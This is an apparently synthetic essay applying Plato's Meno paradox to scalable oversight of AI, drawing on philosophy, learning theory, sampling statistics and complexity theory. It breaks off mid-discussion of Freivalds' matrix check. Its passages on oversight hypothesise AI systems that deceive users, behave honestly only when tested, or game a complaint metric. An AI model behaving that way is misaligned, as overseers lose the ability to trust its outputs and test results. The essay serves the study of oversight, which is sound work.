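# Meno's dilemma and scalable oversight: can an overseer verify an answer that is new to them?

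## What does Meno's dilemma say, and how does it apply to checking an AI?

Meno's dilemma, also called Meno's paradox or the paradox of inquiry, is an argument from a dialogue by Plato that nobody can search for something they do not know. They would not know what to look for, and they would not recognise it if they found it. The dilemma applies to scalable oversight, a branch of AI safety research on how people or weaker AI systems can supervise a more capable AI. An overseer is the person or weaker model that must accept or reject the AI's output. Overseers usually need the output because they do not have the answer themselves, so it is unclear what they could check it against.

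### The passage in Plato

Plato probably wrote the *Meno* about 385 BCE, and he set it in the Athens of 402 BCE, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Plato: Meno*. Meno, a rich and confident visitor of about twenty, asks Socrates whether virtue can be taught. Socrates says he cannot answer because he does not know at all what virtue is, and he asks Meno to tell him. Meno offers a different virtue for every kind of person, then the ability to rule over others, then the power of getting good things justly. Each time, Socrates shows that the answer conflicts with something else Meno believes. For instance, Meno believes that children and slaves can have virtue, though they rule nobody. He also believes that justice is a part of virtue, so his last definition uses part of virtue to define virtue. Meno, who thought he had made many good speeches on the subject, has nothing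 left to say. He compares Socrates to the torpedo fish, which numbs whoever touches it. Socrates replies that he is just as numb and suggests that they look for the answer together.

Meno responds with three questions (80d in the standard numbering). In W. R. M. Lamb's 1924 translation of Plato's *Meno*, he asks how Socrates will look for a thing when he knows nothing of its nature, and which of the things he does not know he will pick as his target. Then he asks, if Socrates did stumble on the right answer, "how will you know it is the thing you did not know?" Socrates restates this as a dilemma (80e), in which a man cannot inquire about what he knows, because he knows it and has no need to, or about what he does not know, because he does not know what to inquire about.

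*Meno's Paradox in Context* (Ebrey, 2014) separates two difficulties in the dilemma. The first is knowing what to aim at. A parent with a crying baby cannot be sure what will calm it, but she knows what calming a baby is like, so some guesses are better than others. Someone looking for the definition of virtue has no such help, because Socrates has insisted that nobody can know what virtue is like, or know its parts, before knowing what it is. Meno could propose definitions forever, even that virtue is putting on a hat, and only luck would bring him to the right one.

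The other difficulty, the recognition problem, is how anyone could tell that an answer is right when they find it. Often this is easy. A man who has lost his keys will recognise them because he knows what they look like. But if he knows only that he is looking for his nephew's favourite thing to play with, he could pick it up, put it down and carry on searching. On Ebrey's reading, the search for virtue is worse than this, because one would already need the definition Socrates wants in order to tell whether one had found it.

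Scholars disagree about whether Socrates' restatement keeps the recognition problem. Gail Fine and Dominic Scott think he drops it, since he speaks only of not knowing what to search for. Ebrey answers that people inquire in order to discover things, so an argument against discovery is also an argument against inquiry. The disagreement hardly matters for checking an AI, because the argument there draws on both speakers. Meno raises the question about recognition, and Socrates adds the case of the person who already knows, which Meno had no reason to raise because neither of them claimed to know.

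It matters what "not knowing at all" means. In the MIT OpenCourseWare edition, the translator calls the Greek phrase very strong and hints at the question of whether knowing is all or nothing. Like Terence Irwin, Fine takes Meno to be describing something like a mental blank. If that is the problem, almost any true belief about the target is enough to solve it. Ebrey objects that neither Meno nor Socrates is in a blank. Meno has plenty of beliefs about virtue, but they do not supply the definition he lacks. That seems the better model for an overseer too. A person judging an AI's medical advice already knows a good deal about being ill, but she may still not know what separates good advice from bad advice that sounds just like it.

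Ebrey points out in *The Meno*, a chapter on the whole dialogue, that the dilemma gives Meno an excellent reason to stop searching and learn from somebody wise. This suits Meno, who habitually relies on the famous orator Gorgias. Anyone who puts a hard question to an AI does something similar. They no longer have to know what to aim at, because the AI proposes an answer, but the harder problem of recognition remains. An overseer still has to tell a wise answer from a merely impressive one.

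### Supervising a system that knows more

An AI needs an overseer who can judge its outputs partly because developers use human judgments to train it. In the standard method for training on human feedback, described in slides from the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, a language model first learns from examples of the behaviour people want. Then a labeller ranks several of the model's outputs from best to worst, and developers use the rankings to train a second model, the reward model, to predict which outputs people will prefer. Finally, they adjust the language model so that its outputs score well with the reward model.

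In those last two stages, the labeller's ranking is the only source of information about which answers are true. If she ranks a wrong answer above a right one because it reads better, the procedure cannot detect the mistake and will produce more answers like the one she preferred.

This works tolerably while the labeller knows more than the model, or can at least look things up. In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) consider what happens after that. They define scalable oversight as the supervision of AI that may be better than people at most of the skills a task requires. By supervision they mean labels, reward signals or critiques that stay reliable past the point where models reach broadly human-level performance. They expected existing methods to need further development wherever a model has important knowledge or abilities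 that people lack, and wherever it is deliberately misleading them. These are separate problems, but an overseer who lacks the model's knowledge is also badly placed to spot deception.

In 2022, researchers could write that no existing system broadly exceeded human abilities, which made scalable oversight awkward to study. AI systems have since exceeded human abilities in some areas. *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026) cites AI proof searches that settled several open problems left by the mathematician Paul Erdős, whose answers no overseer already knew. Researchers have proposed many methods for such cases, including debate between two AIs and chains of AI-assisted checkers. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025) identifies their common goal as letting weaker systems oversee stronger ones.

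### The dilemma for an overseer

*Flood and Harvest* (2026) applies Meno's dilemma, stated at 80d-e, to programs that generate mathematics, and *Where Polanyi Meets Galois* (2026) applies it to science done by AI. Nobody appears to have published a version about scalable oversight, so the one below is a reconstruction. It borrows its layout from the forum post *Meno's Paradox*, which gives a short version of the original dilemma in which inquiry is either unnecessary or impossible.

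1. When an AI delivers an output, the overseer either can tell whether it is right or cannot.
2. If she can tell, she already had the answer.
3. If she already had the answer, she did not need the output, and overseeing it is idle.
4. If she did not already have the answer, she cannot tell whether the output is right.
5. If she cannot tell, her approval carries no information, and her oversight is blind.
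6. So oversight is either idle or blind.

The argument depends almost entirely on two premises: that an overseer can tell whether an answer is correct only if they already have it (step 2), and that an overseer who doesn't have the answer can't tell (step 4). These premises are logically equivalent, so the conclusion follows without step 4. Step 4 does make explicit which outputs are affected. On this argument, the overseer can't check any output that is new to them, and those are the outputs people would want a more capable AI for.

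The two premises also appeal to people for different reasons. Marking an exam seems to require an answer key, so it seems that a person must already have the answer to tell whether a proposed one is right. Most people have also heard two experts contradict each other with equal confidence and had no idea whom to believe, so a person who lacks the answer seems helpless.

If telling whether an answer is right is a matter of degree, the dilemma's two premises rely on different senses of "tell". "If she can tell, she already had the answer" sounds most plausible when telling means settling the matter for good, while "If she cannot tell, her approval carries no information" sounds most plausible when not telling means having no idea at all. An overseer might fall between these extremes and have some idea whether the answer is right. The argument works only if there is no such overseer, or at least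 none when the output is new.

People who work on scalable oversight are betting that the two premises are false. CeSIA, a French AI safety centre, says in its textbook that these techniques are viable only if verifying an answer is easier than generating it. If recognising a correct answer required already having it, checking would be no easier than finding, and the techniques would not be viable.

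### When an approval carries information

An approval "carries no information" when the overseer is as likely to accept a wrong output as a right one. Suppose an AI is right half the time, and an overseer checks 100 of its right outputs and 100 of its wrong ones. If she accepts 90 of the right ones and 30 of the wrong ones, then 90 of the 120 outputs she accepts are right, so her approval raises the chance that an output is right from 50 to 75 per cent. If she instead accepts 90 of each, half of the outputs she accepts are right, so her approval leaves the chance at 50 per cent.

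Her false acceptance rate is the share of wrong outputs she accepts, which is 30 per cent in one case and 90 per cent in the other. Her approval multiplies the odds that an output is right by the share of right outputs she accepts, divided by her false acceptance rate. When the two rates are equal, the ratio is one, and her approval is no evidence that the output is right, however long she spent checking. This is the blind side of the dilemma. Accepting 90 per cent of right outputs therefore doesn't show that an overseer checks well unless we also know what share of wrong outputs she accepts.

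A false acceptance rate depends on which wrong outputs the overseer happens to see, and theorists of computation ask for a stronger guarantee. They imagine a prover, a powerful and untrusted party that supplies an answer and support for it, and an overseer who checks both. The check is sound if a false claim passes only with small probability, whatever the prover does. It is complete if a true claim, honestly supported, passes with high probability. An overseer can get perfect completeness by accepting everything or perfect soundness by rejecting everything, so the challenge is to get both at once.

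The words "whatever the prover does" matter here because a check that works against one model may fail against another. Bowman and colleagues borrow an example from the researcher Ajeya Cotra, in which people with no clinical training try to get a language model to give only appropriate medical advice, without ever asking a clinician or opening the medical literature. They might ask each question in many different ways and keep only the answers that the model gives consistently, with consistent and reasonable-sounding evidence. This ought to catch many errors from a model that blunders at random. It should catch far fewer if the model has absorbed a popular medical error and repeats it every time, and fewer still if training has rewarded the model for evidence that sounds reasonable. The false acceptance rate could be low for the first model and very high for the others, even though the overseers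 do exactly the same thing. Bowman and colleagues acknowledge that the technique carries no guarantee.

The rate at which an overseer accepts wrong outputs is also hard to measure, because someone has to know which outputs were wrong. Experimenters get round this by using tasks that human experts can still judge. In the design that Bowman and colleagues call sandwiching, the model knows more than the participants but less than a group of specialists. The participants work with the model and without help from the specialists, who only score the result at the end. This measures the rate for tasks on which specialists still know more than the model, and experimenters have to hope that it also applies once the model overtakes the specialists.

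### Three outputs, all new

The argument's description of an overseer who lacks "the answer" covers at least three different conditions. Suppose an official has no training in chemistry, mathematics or economics, and an AI gives her a design for a new drug, a proof of a new theorem and a plan for public services. All three are new to her and she could have produced none of them, but she is missing something different in each case.

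She knows the drug should make patients better with tolerable side effects. She cannot tell from a drawing of the molecule whether it will do that, and quite possibly no chemist can either. A trial can link the design to a result she would recognise, but it is slow, and people have to take the drug before anyone knows whether it works. *Verification Is Not Knowledge* (Hullman, 2026) recounts a thought experiment in which the mathematician Terence Tao took the case further. He asked how comfortable people would be with an AI-made cancer treatment that had a formal certificate of correctness and had passed a phase 3 trial, the large late-stage test in patients, if no human understood how it was found. His critics thought a patient with stage 4 cancer would obviously take it. But that patient and Tao may be asking for different things. The patient wants to know that the treatment works, and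 someone who wants to know why it works still has no answer after the trial.

With the proof, the standard is fixed before the AI starts. Ebrey uses geometry as his example of a search that escapes Meno's trap. Someone who knows what result she wants to prove, and how geometrical proofs go, will recognise a proof when she stumbles on one. The official doesn't know how proofs go and may not know what the theorem means, but other people have the skill she lacks, and she can rely on them. Her problem is then deciding whom or what to trust. *Xeno-Interpretability* raises the further possibility that people will be able to verify a proof or use a technology without having the concepts to understand how the AI derived it or why it works. In that case the result is new to the experts too, because they still lack those concepts after checking it.

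The plan for public services is the hardest of the three cases. Yang (2026), in *Why Correct Answers Are Not Enough*, imagines an AI that distributes services among several districts and provides a software-checked proof that no other permitted plan costs less. Residents of some districts object that they would wait far too long. They have found no error in the proof, but they think the requirements should have included a limit on waiting times. Yang sensibly suggests adding their complaint as a new requirement and asking whether any plan can meet it. People would still have to decide how long a wait is acceptable and what they would give up to shorten it.

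This is by far the closest of the three to Meno's predicament. He and Socrates had plenty of candidate definitions, but what they needed in order to judge them was the very thing they were looking for. An official who has to approve the plan may be in that position even if she follows every line of the proof, because nobody has yet settled what a good plan would be. Her false acceptance rate can't be calculated either, because counting the bad plans she approved would require the residents and the planners to agree on which plans were bad.

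## How can anyone recognise an answer they did not already have?

Socrates answers Meno partly with a demonstration. He takes one of Meno's slaves, a boy who has never studied geometry, and gets him to recognise the solution to a problem the boy has just got wrong twice. Much like an overseer, the boy has to accept or reject proposals from somebody who knows far more than he does.

### The geometry lesson

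Socrates draws a square with sides two feet long. The boy agrees that its area is four square feet and that a square twice as big would have an area of eight. Socrates asks how long the sides of the bigger square would be. The boy replies that they would obviously be double, so four feet. Socrates draws that square, and the boy sees that it holds four copies of the original, so its area is 16. The right length must be more than two feet and less than four, so he tries three. But three times three is nine, not eight, and the boy swears that he does not know the answer.

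The boy could never have found the exact side by trying more whole numbers or fractions, because its length is twice the square root of two. A side of 2.8 feet gives an area of 7.84, and a side of 2.83 feet gives slightly more than 8. Socrates has already told him that he can point to the line if he would rather not give a number. Now Socrates puts four of the original squares together to make the big square with an area of 16, and cuts each of the four in half with a diagonal. The diagonals form a tilted square in the middle. It contains four of the halves, each with an area of 2, so its area is 8. Its side, the diagonal of the original square, is the line they were looking for.

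The boy checks each square Socrates proposes by working out its area and seeing whether it is eight. He could have done this before the lesson began, without knowing that the answer was the diagonal. So the dilemma's claim that an overseer who can tell whether an answer is right must already have had it is false, at least here. Someone might object that the boy did have the answer in a sense, because his arithmetic and the number eight together determine it. But in that sense, anyone who can tell when a safe opens already has its combination, even though she would still benefit from being told the numbers.

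Readers often complain that Socrates leads the boy. He says he is only asking questions, but he draws the diagonals himself, and by then the boy is mostly saying yes. This is a good reason to doubt that the boy discovered anything, but a much weaker objection to using the lesson as an example of checking, since an overseer always gets the answer from somebody else.

More worryingly, Socrates could have misled the boy. The boy was as confident in his wrong answer, that doubling the side would double the area, as in anything he said later, and he accepted on sight that a diagonal cuts a square in half. A dishonest teacher could take advantage of that. In a well-known puzzle, someone cuts a square with sides of eight into four pieces and rearranges them into a rectangle measuring 5 by 13. The pieces seem to fit perfectly, so the area seems to have grown from 64 to 65, but there is a long, thin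 gap between them. A pupil who judged by eye would probably accept every step, but multiplying 5 by 13 would show him that something had gone wrong, though he might not be able to say where.

The boy is therefore a good overseer of claims he can settle by counting, but a poor one of claims he can only judge by how a drawing looks. Socrates says that the boy has true opinions, as if in a dream, and would need to answer the same questions many times and in many different ways before he had knowledge. Cotra's untrained overseers question a model about medicine in a similar way. But asking a question in different ways is more likely to expose a mistake in geometry than in medicine, because a wrong area will eventually conflict with something the boy can count.

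### What recollection would add

Socrates' own explanation is that what people call learning is really recollection. He has heard from priests and priestesses that the soul is immortal and learned everything before this life. He argues that nobody has taught the boy geometry, so the true opinions he gives must have been in him already. Ebrey explains that this could help with Meno's dilemma because the boy has the answer in one way, unconsciously, and lacks it in another. He can therefore recognise the answer when he meets it, but he still needs to search for it.

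Ebrey admits that Socrates never explains how unconscious knowledge would let anyone recognise anything. He suggests that recognition works like perception. Someone who sees a photograph of a person she had forgotten may simply remember him, and needs no further reason to believe that it is him. The philosopher Panagiotis Dimas goes further and thinks that recollection comes with a feeling, a kind of "aha!" moment, by which people can identify the right answer. Ebrey rejects this because Socrates never draws attention to what recollecting feels like.

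Neither version would reassure an overseer. People also get the feeling of recognition from false memories and wrong answers, and a persuasive AI could presumably produce it. Even if recognition is as direct as Ebrey suggests, it is only useful if people rarely "recognise" things that are false. Nothing in the dialogue shows this, and the boy already had his immortal soul when he gave the wrong answer, "four".

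According to Thomas's *Daniel Anderson's Interpretation of Recollection*, Anderson argues that the theory of recollection does nothing to solve Meno's paradox and that Plato intended this. Most interpreters think Plato did mean it as an answer, but Socrates says at the end that he would not insist on everything he has said. He would fight only for the claim that people are better and less idle if they believe they should search for what they do not know. Ebrey notes that Socrates points out the boy's progress before explaining how it demonstrates recollection. A reader who doesn't believe in past lives can therefore still accept that the boy has learned something, which seems the sensible way to read the lesson.

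### Are true beliefs enough?

Fine (2014) argues in *The Possibility of Inquiry* that the difference between knowledge and true belief answers Meno. In the *Meno*, knowledge is true belief together with an account of why it is true, so Socrates can say he has no knowledge of virtue and still have many true beliefs about it. On Fine's reading, Meno overlooks this when he treats not knowing as a mental blank. The boy never has knowledge during the lesson, but he uses his true beliefs about squares and multiplication to reject his false ones. Fine gives recollection a separate role, explaining how inquiry can succeed.

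This reply is appealing for an overseer, who always knows something about the task. An AI might give an accounting program to a shopkeeper who can't write code. She knows that the daily sales should add up to the monthly total, so she can reject a program whose figures don't.

Ebrey thinks Fine has made Meno's challenge too easy to answer. Socrates never says that true belief answers the challenge, but he does say that recollection shows what is wrong with it. Greek poets had also long contrasted what the gods know with what people merely believe, so it would be odd if Meno had forgotten about belief. Ebrey takes Meno to be asking how anyone could recognise the kind of definition Socrates wants, one that picks out the single thing that makes every virtuous person virtuous.

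He uses an example to test whether true beliefs could do that. Suppose that virtue is knowledge, and that someone correctly believes that Jeff is virtuous. This belief won't help her recognise that virtue is knowledge. It won't help much if she also correctly believes that Jeff has knowledge, because he might just happen to have both virtue and knowledge. If she correctly believes that Jeff is virtuous *because* he has knowledge, she can recognise the definition. But then she has a true belief and an account of the cause, which is what Socrates means by knowledge. Any belief strong enough to identify the definition therefore seems to be the knowledge she was trying to acquire.

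Ebrey's argument is convincing for explanatory definitions, but most requests to an AI are not for such definitions. The boy only had to find out whether a square had an area of eight, which he could do without understanding why the diagonal works. An overseer can likewise find out whether a program adds correctly without understanding why it works, but an overseer who wants to know what makes a society fair faces Meno's problem.

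Even in the easier cases, the overseer needs true beliefs that conflict with the wrong answers. After his first mistake, the boy correctly believes that the side is longer than two feet and shorter than four, but this gives him no reason to reject three. He can reject three because he also believes that the area should be eight. The shopkeeper's belief about monthly totals lets her catch a program that loses a day's sales, but not one that charges the wrong rate of tax every day. As with Cotra's overseers, her false acceptance rate depends on which of these mistakes the AI makes.

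### Tacit knowledge, or a test?

Philosophers of science had a version of this argument about discovery in the 1960s and 1970s. Michael Polanyi, a chemist turned philosopher, thought Meno's paradox showed that scientists know more than they can put into words. His version of the paradox in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966), quoted in *Polanyi on the Meno Paradox* (Bradie, 1974), is much the same as Socrates' dilemma.

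Polanyi's answer to the dilemma was tacit knowledge, which people have but cannot fully state. One of his examples, retold in *Where Polanyi Meets Galois*, is the kit that police once used to make a picture of a suspect. A witness picks a nose, a mouth and a hairline from a stock of drawings until the picture looks right. She couldn't have described the face well enough for anyone to draw it, but she can match each feature against what she remembers. Polanyi thought that scientists have something similar before they make a discovery. In a passage quoted by Rekveld in *more Meno*, he says that to see a problem is to have "an intimation" that things nobody has yet understood will fit together. Mars Hill Audio quotes him as saying that a "gradient of deepening coherence" then guides scientists until they can stop and claim a discovery. In *Logic of Tacit Inference* (1966), Polanyi compares this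 guidance to perception and denies that explicit inference could ever provide it.

Polanyi's account is quite plausible as a description of how experienced scientists work, but it is less helpful to an overseer. The witness can recognise the suspect because she has already seen him, whereas the overseer has not seen the new answer before. Scientists haven't seen their discoveries in advance either, so Polanyi relies on their sense that things are starting to fit together. He accepts that this sense can be wrong, since he says a problem is good only if the intimation is true. An overseer who approved whatever seemed most coherent would therefore approve many falsehoods.

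Bradie replied that tacit knowledge is not needed, because the paradox as Polanyi states it is easy to resolve. In 1976 Herbert Simon, an economist and one of the founders of AI, agreed. According to *Where Polanyi Meets Galois*, Simon rejected the premise that someone who knows what they are looking for has no problem left. People can know what would count as a solution without having one. To search for one, they need only a test they can apply to any proposed solution and a generator, which is a way of producing candidates to test.

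Simon's example was Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number greater than two is the sum of two prime numbers. Someone who wants to refute it can go through the even numbers in order, looking for two primes that add up to each. 28 is 5 plus 23 and 100 is 3 plus 97, so neither refutes the conjecture. She knows what a counterexample would be like and would recognise one at once, although she may never find one and there may be none. She doesn't need a hunch about where a counterexample might be to search for it or recognise it.

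In the geometry lesson, the boy had a good test, which was to work out the area, but he generated candidates by guessing numbers, which could never have produced the answer. Socrates gave him a better candidate, and the same test worked on it. Similarly, an overseer with a good test doesn't have to know how the AI came up with its answer. Simon also expected that people could write down the rules of thumb that guide a search. *Where Polanyi Meets Galois* argues that he was wrong, because the strongest systems for playing games and proving theorems rely on learned judgements that nobody can state. If so, Polanyi was partly right about finding answers, but Simon was still right that people with a good enough test don't need to understand how an answer was found.

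Simon does not explain where the test comes from. Anyone who understands Goldbach's conjecture has a test, because they know what would refute it. Proof-checking software, which a later section covers, provides one for much of mathematics. But Socrates and Meno have no such test for definitions of virtue.

When people can't recognise a good answer directly, they often test for something else. Suppose a company wants its AI to handle complaints well, and it counts how many customers complain again within a week. An AI could do well on this test by solving people's problems or by making it harder to complain. Somebody has to notice that the test doesn't distinguish between them, which again raises Meno's question of how the company would recognise a good test if it didn't already have one.

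This position is easier than it sounds. The company needs only one test for thousands of complaints, so it can take its time examining the test and try it on complaints where it already knows what happened. But people still have to decide what the test should measure, and they may find this as hard to put into words as Polanyi thought.

### Asking for a mark of truth

In "Thoroughly Modern Meno", a chapter in Earman's collection *Inference, Explanation, and Other Frustrations* (1992), the philosophers Clark Glymour and Kevin Kelly treat Meno's challenge mathematically. They take Meno to be asking for a mark of truth, a feature that people can detect and that all true claims and no false ones have. They find this more interesting than the reading they attribute to many commentators, starting with Aristotle, in which Meno asks how we recognise an object. That question has a simple answer, because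 we can recognise an object without knowing everything about it.

In their version, Socrates is looking for a definition with a fixed form, such as "a person is virtuous exactly when they are just and brave". His evidence comes one fact at a time. He learns that one person is virtuous, that another is not brave, and so on, and if he carries on for ever he will eventually learn every such fact. He can announce at any point that a definition is true. Glymour and Kelly say that he can come to know a definition that is true in his own world only if he meets three conditions:

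- (i) In whatever order the evidence from his world arrives, he eventually announces that the definition is true.
- (ii) In every possible world that has a true definition of this form, he would eventually announce a true one, and he would never announce a false one.
- (iii) In every possible world that has no true definition of this form, he would never announce one at all.

The last two conditions rule out luck. If Socrates would have announced "just and brave" whatever the evidence, he might happen to be right, but nobody would say he had recognised the truth.

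Nobody can meet all three conditions. Suppose Socrates has met a thousand people, and those who are just and brave are exactly those who are virtuous. He announces his definition. In another possible world, those thousand people are the same, but the next person he meets is just, brave and wicked. He would have the same evidence there and make the same announcement, which would be false. This breaks condition (ii) or (iii). Waiting until he has met a million people makes no difference, because there is always a next person. If he never announces anything, he breaks condition (i). On this understanding of knowledge, Meno's argument is valid.

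Socrates can do better when the definitions are false. A single wicked person who is just and brave conclusively refutes the definition of virtue as justice and bravery. If he starts with a finite list of qualities, the number of possible definitions is also finite. With ten qualities, a definition can require each one, exclude it or leave it out, which makes fewer than 60,000 combinations. If none of them is true, he will eventually meet a counterexample to every one, and he can then conclude with certainty that virtue has no definition of this form. He can't conclude this if nobody has told him which qualities to consider, since the right one might be missing from his list.

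Goldbach's conjecture has the same asymmetry. One even number greater than 2 that was not the sum of two primes would refute it, but no number of successful cases would prove it. MacCartney (1990), in *On the Use of Pseudo-Empirical Induction in Mathematics*, notes that by 1980 mathematicians had checked every even number up to 100 million without finding a counterexample, but the next one could still have failed. So Simon's test lets people recognise a counterexample, but they can't use it to recognise that none exists by checking cases. They would need a proof for that, which is a different kind of answer and has a different test.

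### Arriving without knowing it

Glymour and Kelly think that Meno asks for too much. He wants people not only to reach the truth by a reliable method but also to know when the method has succeeded. They therefore drop the announcement and ask for a procedure that always has a current best guess:

- (i*) In whatever order the evidence from the actual world arrives, the procedure eventually guesses the true definition and never changes its guess again.
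- (ii*) In every possible world that has a true definition of this form, the procedure would eventually settle on a true one in the same way.

A simple procedure meets both conditions. Socrates lists all the possible definitions and always guesses the first one he hasn't yet refuted. He will eventually find a counterexample to each false definition above the true one, but never to the true one itself, so after a finite time he reaches it and stays there. He never knows that it is the true one, because as far as he can tell the next person might refute it too.

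*Flood and Harvest* (2026) takes the same approach. It describes Meno's paradox as a problem about learning in the limit, a subject whose mathematical study E. Mark Gold founded in 1967, and concludes that the dilemma is false because "convergence without recognition is possible". The paper is about programs that see examples from a set and then produce new items from it. Suppose a program knows that a hidden set consists of the multiples of 2, of 4, of 8, or of some higher power of 2. It sees 48, then 24, then 40. The smallest set that fits is the multiples of 8, so the program suggests 64. That is correct whether the hidden set is the multiples of 8, 4 or 2, because every multiple of 8 is also a multiple of 4 and of 2. The program can go on giving correct answers forever without being able to say which set it is drawing from, since a later example, such as 12, might show that the set is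 larger than the multiples of 8.

In this example the program does eventually settle on the right set. Gold proved that for some collections, no learner can always do this. But *Flood and Harvest* explains that later work showed a program can learn to produce only new members of the hidden set, for any collection of infinite sets that can be put in a numbered list. To avoid mistakes, it may have to leave out many members, as the program above does if it produces only multiples of 8 when the hidden set is the multiples of 4.

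Glymour and Kelly's weaker standard also has limits. It works for definitions of the kind Socrates wanted, but not for the full range of claims that mix "for every" with "there is". No procedure eventually accepts every true claim of that kind for good and drops every false one for good. One such claim is "For every safeguard, there is some question that gets past it". An overseer can't prove it by finding a question that gets past one safeguard, or refute it by failing to find a question that gets past another.

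Convergence on the truth is a good reason to think inquiry is worth the trouble. Scientists can often rely on this, because they can publish their best theory and replace it later. An overseer usually has to approve or reject an output now, and expecting to be right eventually doesn't help her decide.

### When the overseer has to decide today

Suppose an overseer wants to know whether an AI system ever deceives its users. Until she catches it deceiving someone, she believes that it never does, and from then on she believes that it does. If she examines its answers indefinitely and any deception eventually comes to light, her belief will converge on the truth in every case. She is right from the start if the system never deceives anyone, and from the first time she catches it if it does.

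But the policy can't help her decide whether to release the system this afternoon. Until someone discovers a deception, she will believe the same thing whether or not the system is honest. If she releases it, she may not learn that it is deceptive until it deceives somebody about something important.

"This system never deceives" is a universal claim, like Goldbach's conjecture or Socrates' definition. A single deceptive answer would refute it, but no number of honest answers can establish it. Refuting it is harder than refuting Goldbach's conjecture, where anyone can check a counterexample's arithmetic. The overseer has to recognise that an answer is deceptive, which may require knowing the truth about the question she asked. So she can have the evidence against a false claim for years and still fail to refute it.

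The overseer can more easily support a weaker claim. If she picks 3,000 answers at random and finds no deception in any of them, she can be about 95 per cent confident that the system deceives less than once in a thousand answers. If it deceived once in a thousand, she would have had only about a 5 per cent chance of seeing 3,000 honest answers in a row. This is how people establish that most things are safe enough to use. But a system that answers a million questions a day could still deceive users nearly a thousand times a day. The calculation also holds only if she can spot deception and the system behaves with its users as it did in her sample.

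Glymour and Kelly would call that last assumption background knowledge. Meno's argument is powerful because Socrates has to succeed in every possible world. If he already knows that he is in one of a few worlds, he has much less to rule out. They suggest that recollection narrows the possibilities in this way for Plato. On one of their two reconstructions, the soul contains the right definitions, and examples help bring them to mind. On the other, it contains a finite list of candidates, and Socrates has to work out from examples which one is virtue. If there are three candidates and he has refuted two, he knows that the third is right, so he has his mark of truth back without having met everyone in the world.

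*Flood and Harvest* gives recollection the same role, comparing it to a program's assumption that the hidden set comes from a known collection. Without some such assumption, according to the paper, "the paradox simply holds". Recognising the answer therefore requires some prior knowledge, though not past lives. But the list of candidates might be wrong. If the true definition of virtue was never among the three, Socrates will refute two and mistakenly announce the third, with no warning of the error.

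An overseer takes the same risk when she assumes that a system behaves the same way whether or not anyone is testing it. Without that assumption, the system's 3,000 honest answers are evidence only of how it behaves in tests. More tests of the same kind can't support the assumption, since a system that was honest only under testing would pass them all. She needs other support for it, such as what she knows about how the developers built the system. Glymour and Kelly point out that people constantly use conjectures about one question as background knowledge for others, and that when such a conjecture fails, they have to reconsider the problems where they relied on it. If the overseer later finds that the system did behave differently under testing, she will have to reopen every approval she based on those tests.

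## When is checking an answer easier than finding it?

An overseer who has to decide today needs a check she can finish today, even if finding the answer would have taken her years. Computer scientists compare the two jobs by counting the steps a computer needs for each, and for some problems finding an answer takes vastly more steps than checking it.

### A hundred yes-or-no choices

Suppose a couple are planning a wedding with 100 possible guests, and their families have given them 400 short rules, such as "invite Ann or Bob" and "if Carla comes, leave out Dev". Each guest is either invited or not, so there are 2^100 possible guest lists, or about 1.27 × 10^30. A computer that tried a billion lists every second would need about 40 trillion years to try them all. But if an AI gives the couple a list, they can check it against each of the 400 rules in an afternoon.

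Computer scientists call this kind of problem satisfiability. A guest list that obeys every rule is a certificate, extra information that makes a claim quick to check. Here the claim is that such a list exists. A check is quick if the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size, such as its square or cube. For 100 guests, the cube is a million, while the number of possible lists has 31 digits.

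P is the class of yes-or-no problems that a computer can solve quickly. NP is the class in which every "yes" has a certificate that a computer can check quickly. Every problem in P is also in NP, because a computer that can solve a problem quickly can confirm a "yes" without a certificate. Nobody knows whether the reverse is true. If it were, every certificate that was quick to check would also be quick to find. Finding out whether satisfiability can be solved quickly would settle the question, because a quick method for it would give a quick method for every problem in NP.

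Most theorists believe that P and NP differ, but the question is still open in December 2026. In *Respect the P v NP Problem* (2026), a post on the blog *Computational Complexity*, the theorist Lance Fortnow wrote that the field doesn't have a viable approach. One difficulty is that a fast method need not search for anything. Fortnow's co-blogger, Bill Gasarch, made up an absurd way to find out whether a network contains k people who all know one another. It calculates numbers called eigenvalues from the network and checks whether two in prime-numbered positions are more than 1/k apart. This doesn't work, but anyone who wants to prove that P differs from NP has to rule out every such method, however strange. Fortnow and Gasarch went on to discuss several new AI results in their field on the blog that autumn. One of these, Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), narrows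 the gap between checking and finding but doesn't close it.

Whether P equals NP matters less to an overseer than she might think. If someone discovered a fast way to solve satisfiability, guest lists would be just as easy to check as they are now, and she wouldn't need an AI to find them. In the terms of Meno's dilemma, her oversight might become unnecessary, but it would still be possible. A proof that P differs from NP wouldn't guarantee that any particular answer was hard to find, because it would concern the hardest cases as problems grow. A good program may well find the guest list for one wedding in a second.

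### When the answer is no

Suppose the AI tells the couple that no guest list obeys all the rules. Sometimes this is easy to check. If one rule is "invite Ann" and another is "leave out Ann", the couple need only read those two. But the contradiction may involve all 400 rules. The AI could list a broken rule for every possible guest list, but the couple would need trillions of years to read it. Nobody knows of a kind of proof that is short for every impossible set of rules, and most theorists doubt that one exists.

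Goldbach's conjecture has the same asymmetry. This asymmetry matters for overseers because they often want to know that something doesn't exist. An AI that finds a bug in a program can supply the input that makes the program crash, but one that reports no bugs may have no comparable evidence to offer, even if it is right.

### Checking a product without multiplying

Some answers are quick to check without any certificate. The usual way to multiply two matrices (tables of numbers), each with 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns, takes a billion multiplications. In 1977 the computer scientist Rūsiņš Freivalds published a much faster way to check the result.

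Suppose an AI has multiplied two matrices, A and B, and reports that the product is C. The overseer makes a vector, a list of random ones and zeros, by tossing a coin for each column of C. She multiplies B by the vector and then A by the result. She also multiplies C by the vector. If C is right, the two final vectors must agree.

For example, let A have the rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and let B have the rows (2, 0) and (1, 2). The product has the rows (4, 4) and (10, 8), but the AI reports (4, 4) and (10, 9). Two coins can land in four ways:

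| Random vector | A times (B times the vector) | C times the vector | Mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | missed |
| (1, 0) | (4, 10) | (4, 10) | missed |
| (0, 1) | (4, 8) | (4, 9) | caught |
| (1, 1) | (8, 18) | (8, 19) | caught |

The overseer has at most a 1/2 chance of missing a mistake, however large the matrices are and wherever the mistake is. To see why, we can pick any wrong entry in C and treat the coin for its column as the last one tossed. Heads adds that entry's error to the discrepancy in its row, and tails adds nothing. The two possible discrepancies differ, so at least one is nonzero and exposes the mistake.

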